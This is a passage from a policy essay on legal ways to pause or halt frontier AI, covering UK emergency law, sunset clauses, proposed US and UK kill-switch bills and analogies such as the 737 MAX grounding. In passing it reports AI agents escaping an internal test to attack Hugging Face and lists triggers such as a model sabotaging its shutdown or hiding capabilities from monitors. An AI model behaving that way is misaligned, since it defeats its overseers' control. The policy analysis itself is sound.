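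Britain's government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but has not introduced a bill. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on evaluating advanced AI in September 2025. Congress has not passed that bill or the Sanders bill, and both will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

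A halt order might speed up the passage of ordinary legislation by making AI the legislature's most urgent business. It might also slow it down, because legislators may feel that the danger has been dealt with while training is stopped, and whoever benefits if no law passes has a reason to stall. In Britain that would be the developers, and in the United States it would be a president who already has the powers he wants.

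### Why Britain did not use its emergency law for Covid-19

The Coronavirus Act was more than 300 pages long. Parliament could pass it in six days partly because officials had already drafted much of it for an influenza pandemic bill, after a planning exercise in 2016.

Ministers ordered the national lockdown in England on 26 March 2020 under a different Act, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which gives them standing powers over infectious diseases. An urgent procedure allowed them to make the rules before any vote, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, both Houses would have had to approve the rules within a week of their being laid before Parliament and again every month.

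Ministers already had a standing power and a nearly finished bill, so they had little reason to risk a court case over whether emergency regulations were necessary. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) confirms that the government considered using the emergency powers for coronavirus but concludes that they "have not needed to be used." The government has neither a standing power nor a published bill for AI, so it could more easily defend emergency regulations as necessary but would have nothing ready to replace them.

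### A fast law with its own deadline

When parliament passes a bill in a few days, members have little time to find its mistakes. In *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), the House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that ministers explain to Parliament why a bill needs to go so fast. It also recommended that fast-tracked bills normally contain a sunset clause, and that the minister explain why if a bill has none.

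Most of the temporary provisions in the UK's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Switzerland requires urgent statutes to have an end date. If citizens demand a referendum on such a statute, it also lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Voters approved the Covid-19 Act in June 2021.

An AI statute that Parliament rushed through to replace a halt order would probably have a deadline too, perhaps two years instead of 30 days. A twenty-year pause under a two-year sunset clause would need nine renewals after the first Act, or 18 votes in the two Houses. If each vote had a 99 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the pause would have about an 83 percent chance of lasting, compared with less than 1 percent under monthly regulations. Each of these votes would probably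 be harder to win, though, because opponents would have two years to prepare for it.

A sunset clause can also give legislators time to write a better law. In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the European rules that required telephone companies to keep records of calls. Britain's Parliament preserved the practice that July by passing the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which was due to expire on 31 December 2016. Three reviews of surveillance law followed, and the government published a draft bill for a parliamentary committee to examine. The permanent law received royal assent on 29 November 2016, a month before the deadline. While the temporary act was still in force, the High Court found parts of it incompatible with EU law.

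An AI halt could follow the same course, from an emergency order lasting weeks to a short Act lasting a year or two and then a full statute. The short Act and the full statute would each need a majority. A general election could easily fall between them, and the new government might end the pause without a vote by letting the short Act expire.

### Writing the law beforehand

Much of this difficulty disappears if the statute is at least drafted before the emergency. The Swiss energy crisis of 2022 shows how much time this can save. Officials began preparing a bill in March to lend money to essential power companies, and the government sent it to parliament in May. In early September Axpo, one of the largest of these companies, came close to running out of cash. On 5 September the Federal Council issued an emergency ordinance that took its terms from the unfinished bill and offered Axpo a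 loan, which it never had to use. The statute was in force by 1 October, 26 days after the ordinance.

In the same case, parliament had refused in June to treat the bill as urgent, partly because members thought the government could use emergency powers if it had to. A broad emergency law can thus make legislators less willing to prepare for a danger they have already seen. The Federal Council itself concluded that foreseeable events should not, as a rule, require emergency law.

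In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, argued that the government lacks the powers it needs to intervene in an AI crisis. Britain relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which the think tank called "imperfect and fragile," according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Nathan Gevao. The think tank wants the promised AI bill to give ministers emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. It also wants companies to report serious incidents.

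The Civil Contingencies Act arguably allows most of this already, but no government has tested it and its penalties are low. Under an AI statute, companies would know their duties in advance and, ideally, officials would have practised using their powers. Those powers would best suit an acute incident, such as a model that is already causing harm. A lasting pause would need further provisions on how long a ban on training can continue and who decides when it ends.

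Drafting early has drawbacks. Britain's draft influenza bill did not provide for a national lockdown because planners had not expected one. A draft AI bill could be just as wrong about the next danger, particularly if it relies on a fixed amount of computing power. Drafting in secret also lets the government take its time over the bill and then give parliament only a few days to consider it.

Publishing the draft would reduce secrecy, and Britain has tried this. In 2011 the government published emergency bills that would have extended the time police could hold terrorism suspects without charge from 14 to 28 days. It planned to introduce them only in a crisis. A committee of both Houses warned that Parliament might be in recess or dissolved when the need arose, and that members could hardly debate the case for the powers without prejudicing the suspects' trials. It preferred a standing power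 that ministers could activate, with Parliament reviewing its use. Legislators might also struggle to debate an emergency AI bill openly if the evidence concerned one company's unreleased model or came from an intelligence agency.

The government could also change the emergency law itself. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a review of the 2004 Act that would also consider changes to the Act's conditions and time limits. The UK government agreed to the review in a response that a minister presented to MPs on 25 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). It was more guarded about the Inquiry's proposal that rules made under public health law without a prior vote should typically expire within two months. It called sunset clauses useful but said each emergency would need its own approach.

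The Cabinet Office invited views on the Act from 14 July to 4 October 2026, and asked among other things whether the conditions for using emergency powers are still appropriate. It promised to respond within 12 weeks, by 27 December, and the full review is due in Parliament by March 2027. Reform is far from certain, because the 2022 review recommended no change to the powers, and 77 percent of those who answered a question about the conditions for using them opposed changing those conditions.

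One possible reform, borrowed from Switzerland, would let emergency regulations last for, say, three months instead of 30 days if ministers introduced a replacement bill within the first month. Both Houses could still end the regulations early. A second deadline, for passing the bill, would avoid the Swiss problem of proposals sitting in parliament for years. But only an Act of Parliament can change the time limits, so a government that wanted to pause AI training would need parliamentary time for a bill either way, and might do better to use that time for the AI statute.

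## Halts under ordinary statutes and AI bills, and when they end

A dedicated AI statute would remove the 30-day limit, but somebody would still have to decide when a halt ends. The US government stopped access to two AI models in June 2026 without publicly settling this, and several bills proposed since then also leave it open.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, but with added classifiers, programs that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department issued its order against foreign nationals. The order covered even Anthropic's own staff, so the company withdrew both models.

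The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, according to Perez. It cited national security and called the order an export control. The order had no publicly known deadline and did not need congressional approval. Access returned in stages up to 1 July, once Anthropic had blocked the known way around its safeguards. Evidence of a fix therefore ended the halt, much as an end condition would, but no published standard specified how good the fix had to be. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, though only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

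If the order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as its description suggests, it could have stayed in force indefinitely. That Act has no expiry date, requires no declaration of emergency and exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual court review. After the previous export statute lapsed in August 2001, presidents kept its controls in force for 17 years under a declared emergency, which they renewed by annual notice until Congress passed the 2018 Act.

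The June order is not known to have stopped Anthropic from training its next model. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a government could use them to keep foreign researchers off a training run. That would slow down a company that employs many of them, but American staff could still finish the run. The June executive order on frontier AI would not have helped stop training either, because its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for developing new ones. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request that summer under a voluntary agreement, and did so under protest.

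### Bills that would stop a system in use

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may restart.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July, has the most explicit halt power of the proposals. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users, stop running a model or shut it down once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its capabilities from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed an order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, compared with a maximum of £5,000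 under emergency regulations in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

If the Secretary issues an order on 1 March 2027, the company has 48 hours, until 3 March, to ask for reconsideration, and must obey the order in the meantime. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 8 March to answer, and silence counts as refusal. The company then has until 30 April to file a case in a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges to decide it.

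The order has no end date. The Secretary must report it to Congress, but the bill gives Congress no vote on it and sets no test the company could pass to get it lifted. The 48 hours for requesting reconsideration are also very short. OpenAI needed four days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so a company might have to make its request before it understood the failure. By the time it had a repair to show, the only formal route left might be the appeals court.

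This power is poorly suited to pausing training. All the actions the bill lists concern systems that already exist. Because the bill says an order "may include" these actions, a bold Secretary could argue that the list is not exhaustive, but could still act only after an incident. The bill also covers only companies that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that was training a dangerous model but sold nothing would not be covered unless the Secretary widened the definition through the yearly rule-making the bill allows.

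Even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they escaped. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the open internet is not one. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill does not deal with this case.

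In Britain, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down AI systems or whole data centres. MPs from several parties supported it. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in use had helped to compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Within seven days the minister would have to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. The Civil Contingencies Act also uses a seven-day period, but it requires both Houses to vote to keep the measure, while NC12 provides only for debate.

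NC12 is clearer than the American bill about what happens after a shutdown. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to follow a set review process, report the incident and take steps to prevent another. The High Court could cancel or change the minister's requirements where officials had stepped in to enforce them, and could award compensation. But the closure would have no final date, so a data centre might stay closed for a very long time if its operator could not find the cause of the incident.

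Shutting down a data centre stops every training run inside it, so NC12 could have interrupted training indirectly. But a minister could not have used it to act against an unfinished model because of a forecast, or to keep other data centres closed when the attack involved only one.

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after the US order. During the debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited the loss of Fable 5 as an example of how a foreign government's decision could disrupt Britain's digital plans (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs voted on three amendments that day, but not on NC12 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a wider version that also covered AI providers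 and carried a prison sentence of up to two years (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

The British government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or developers built it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a serious objection to a British pause on training, since most of the largest training runs are abroad. The objection is weaker against shutting down a British data centre that is being used for an attack.

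In October the government tabled its own clause instead. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Secondary legislation would set the detailed rules (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Bill has been in development for more than five years (Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*), and it returned to the Commons on 24 November for votes on the Lords' changes (Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026)).

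Other government amendments to the same Bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would put a time limit in an ordinary statute. They would let ministers tell, for example, an electricity company to stop using a supplier's software for reasons of national security. Ministers would first have to make regulations naming the kinds of company they can direct. In urgent cases they could do so without a prior vote, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The count would stop whenever either House adjourned for more than four days, so regulations made just before a six-week recess could last ten weeks without a vote. Ministers could also make the regulations again after they lapsed, as they can under the 2004 Act. The amendments set no expiry date for the directions themselves.

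Anthropic has also drafted a bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would check the evidence before the halt instead of months afterwards, which is an advantage for developers. But a government that wanted to pause the whole field would have to prove its case one model at a time, and would struggle to show that the danger from a half-trained model was imminent.

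### Bills that would stop development

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, so the pause would not need an incident to trigger it or a renewal vote to continue. Of the proposals here, it comes closest to the lasting pause that the Future of Life Institute and others have asked for.

Its weakness is that a regulator can set rules without making AI safe. A regulator friendly to the industry could end the pause within weeks by publishing a few pages of undemanding rules, while a hostile one could prolong it for years by continuing to consult. Companies could also challenge the rules in court, so the statute would have to specify whether the pause returns if a judge strikes them down after training has resumed.

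The Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress legislates. Because 41 senators can usually block a bill, a minority could keep the moratorium in place even if most of Congress wanted to end it. The moratorium would limit the growth of computing power, but frontier training would remain lawful, and developers could continue it in their existing data centres with better algorithms each year.

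| Measure | What it stops | When it ends | Use for a training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Foreign nationals' access to two models | When the government accepted a fix | None directly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system in use, after an incident | No date; the Secretary or a court must act | Very little |
| Amendment NC12 | AI systems or data centres, after a network compromise | After a review and repairs, or by court order | Only for runs inside a closed data centre |
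| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development | When a regulator has set safety rules | Yes |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | New AI data centres | When Congress legislates | Partial; existing sites can keep training |

### Three long halts in other fields

Governments have used ordinary statutes to halt other technologies for much longer than 30 days. On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. The statute it used lets the agency issue emergency safety orders at once, without a presidential declaration of emergency or approval from Congress. The grounding was to last until the FAA rescinded it, which it did on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. A British minister would have needed 21 sets of emergency regulations to cover the same period.

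Before the grounding could end, Boeing had to change the flight-control software, airlines had to separate some wiring and retrain their pilots, and each aircraft had to pass a test flight. Boeing kept predicting an earlier return, and in December 2019 the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the company's timetable was unrealistic. The agency held out even though Boeing, one of the country's largest exporters, lost about $20 billion over the affair.

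This is encouraging for people who want an end condition, but the FAA knew what it had to fix. Investigators had the wreckage and flight data, and engineers could test whether new software stopped the aircraft from pushing its own nose down. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a much more capable AI system will do what people intend. The FAA's record is also a warning, because it left much of the safety assessment to Boeing before the crashes and was among the last major regulators to ground the aircraft after them. Other countries decided for themselves when to lift their groundings. European regulators cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on it again until 2023.

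The 2010 suspension of deepwater drilling was closer to a pause on a whole field. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill, the US Interior Department used its standing powers over offshore leases to suspend deepwater drilling on 28 May for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension 25 days later because the department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. Some of the experts the department had consulted complained that they had never endorsed a blanket ban.

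The department made a new order on 12 July with a longer explanation, and defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of the depth of the water. It lifted this order on 12 October, seven weeks early. But companies still needed permits under stricter safety rules, and the first permit for the kind of well the ban had covered came only on 28 February 2011, nine months after the first order. The permit system thus prolonged the halt, and it also allowed drilling to restart well by well. A licence for each large training run could stagger the end of an AI pause in the same way.

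Congress renews the longest of the three halts every year. Since December 2015, a provision in each annual budget has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money even to acknowledge an application for a clinical trial involving human embryos with deliberate, heritable genetic changes. Such a trial can't lawfully begin without going through the agency, so the provision works as a ban. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee soon restored it.

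The ban is easy to renew because it is part of a law that Congress has to pass anyway. Its supporters rarely need to win a separate vote, so its opponents have to get it removed. Few companies lose money because of it, whereas frontier developers would fight a ban on training much harder. Congress also could not simply copy the method, because American developers do not need a licence to train a model. It would first have to create a licence requirement, and then one sentence in a budget could stop the regulator from issuing any licences.

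### Ways to end a pause

A legislature could give a lasting pause a fixed term, such as five or ten years, but extending it would then take a new law. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Polls in 2004 found that most Americans wanted to keep the ban, and President Bush had said he would sign an extension. But opponents only had to prevent a vote on an extension, and the ban expired when Congress did not pass one.

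A yearly vote on renewing the pause would catch mistakes sooner but give opponents more chances to end it. Such renewals can continue almost indefinitely. Parliament has had to keep renewing Britain's law on military discipline, in one form or another, since 1689, and now does so every year, with a new Act every five years. But hardly anyone in Parliament wants an army without discipline, whereas many legislators would be glad to see a pause on AI training lapse. The vote could be safer if the law required a licence for each training run and legislators decided each year whether the regulator could issue licences. If a budget dispute then closed the regulator's office, nobody could issue licences and the pause would continue.

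If a regulator decides when the pause ends, legislators do not have to judge technical evidence, but they must write a condition the regulator can apply. A requirement that a safety standard be in force is easy to check but may mean little. A requirement that developers can reliably control the model addresses what people care about, but a cautious regulator might never find it met, and one under pressure might find it met too soon. Procedural rules could reduce both risks, although they would not supply the missing test for safety. A statute could let a developer apply with evidence, give the regulator perhaps 180 days to publish a reasoned answer, and allow an appeal. It could also delay any decision to end the pause for 60 days so that the legislature had time to overrule it.

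Drafters could require regular reviews instead of setting a deadline. The International Whaling Commission did this in 1982, when it voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season and promised a full assessment of the effects by 1990. In 1994 it accepted a method its scientists had developed for setting cautious catch limits, but the moratorium is still in force after forty years. Ending it takes three-quarters of the votes. Supporters have good reasons to keep it, including the suffering of whales, but it is no longer the temporary measure that members agreed to. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. An international pause on AI that nobody could end might lose members in the same way, and a country that left to train frontier models would pose a far greater danger than one that resumed whaling.

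The law could also let training resume but bring the pause back automatically if a danger sign appeared, such as a model that resisted shutdown. When the UN Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015, it provided that they would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to accept that they had. The United States had tried the same thing in 2020 and failed, because most of the Council thought it had lost the right to complain when it left the nuclear agreement.

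An automatic pause on AI would cause similar disputes over whether the sign had appeared. The developer would often see it first, in its own tests, and would have a strong reason to describe it as something else. Independent evaluators inside the company would help. Even if the pause returned promptly, every model that developers had finished in the meantime would still exist. A regulator with an adequate standing power to order a pause might not need the automatic rule. When a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It let them fly again within three weeks, after inspections, but held Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month until October 2025.

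### An endless ban or an accidental expiry

All these designs must specify whether the pause expires or continues if the legislature does nothing, and either default can turn out to be wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance frontier training is still too dangerous when a deadline arrives. Suppose also that legislators would fail to renew a necessary pause 20 percent of the time and fail to repeal an unnecessary one 60 percent of the time, because someone must take responsibility for the risk of repeal. A pause that expires by default would then end too early in 14 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.2), and one that continues by default would last too long in 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6). The example illustrates that either mistake could be fairly common.

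So the choice depends largely on how much harm each mistake would do. On Bostrom's figures, a needless year of delay does about as much harm as a two-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe. If legislators correct a needless ban after one year, letting the pause continue by default is better whenever a wrongful expiry would raise the risk by more than about 2.6 points. If the needless ban lasts five years, the threshold is about 13 points. Someone who thinks that resuming too early would be very dangerous will still prefer continuation, but someone who thinks it would add only a few points of risk should worry more about a needless ban that lasts for years.

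The mistakes also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary ban next year, though it can't give back the lives that earlier medical progress might have saved. If a needed ban lapses and a developer finishes a dangerous model, a new ban will not remove the copies. This favours continuing a ban, but only while repeal remains a real possibility. A regulator that has spent ten years inspecting data centres will have staff and a budget to protect, which gives it a reason to oppose repeal.

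Drafters can lower the risk of accidental expiry without making the pause permanent. A statute could extend the pause for 90 days if a renewal vote is tied, delayed or never held, giving legislators time to try again. A clear majority against the pause in both chambers would end it at once. Opponents could still win, but they would have to vote openly for training to resume. The statute could also guarantee a vote on ending the pause, as Canada's *Emergencies Act* does when twenty members of the Commons ask for one, so that party leaders could not prolong it by refusing to schedule a debate. If the 90 days passed without a decision, the pause would end, and developers would then need a licence for each large training run.
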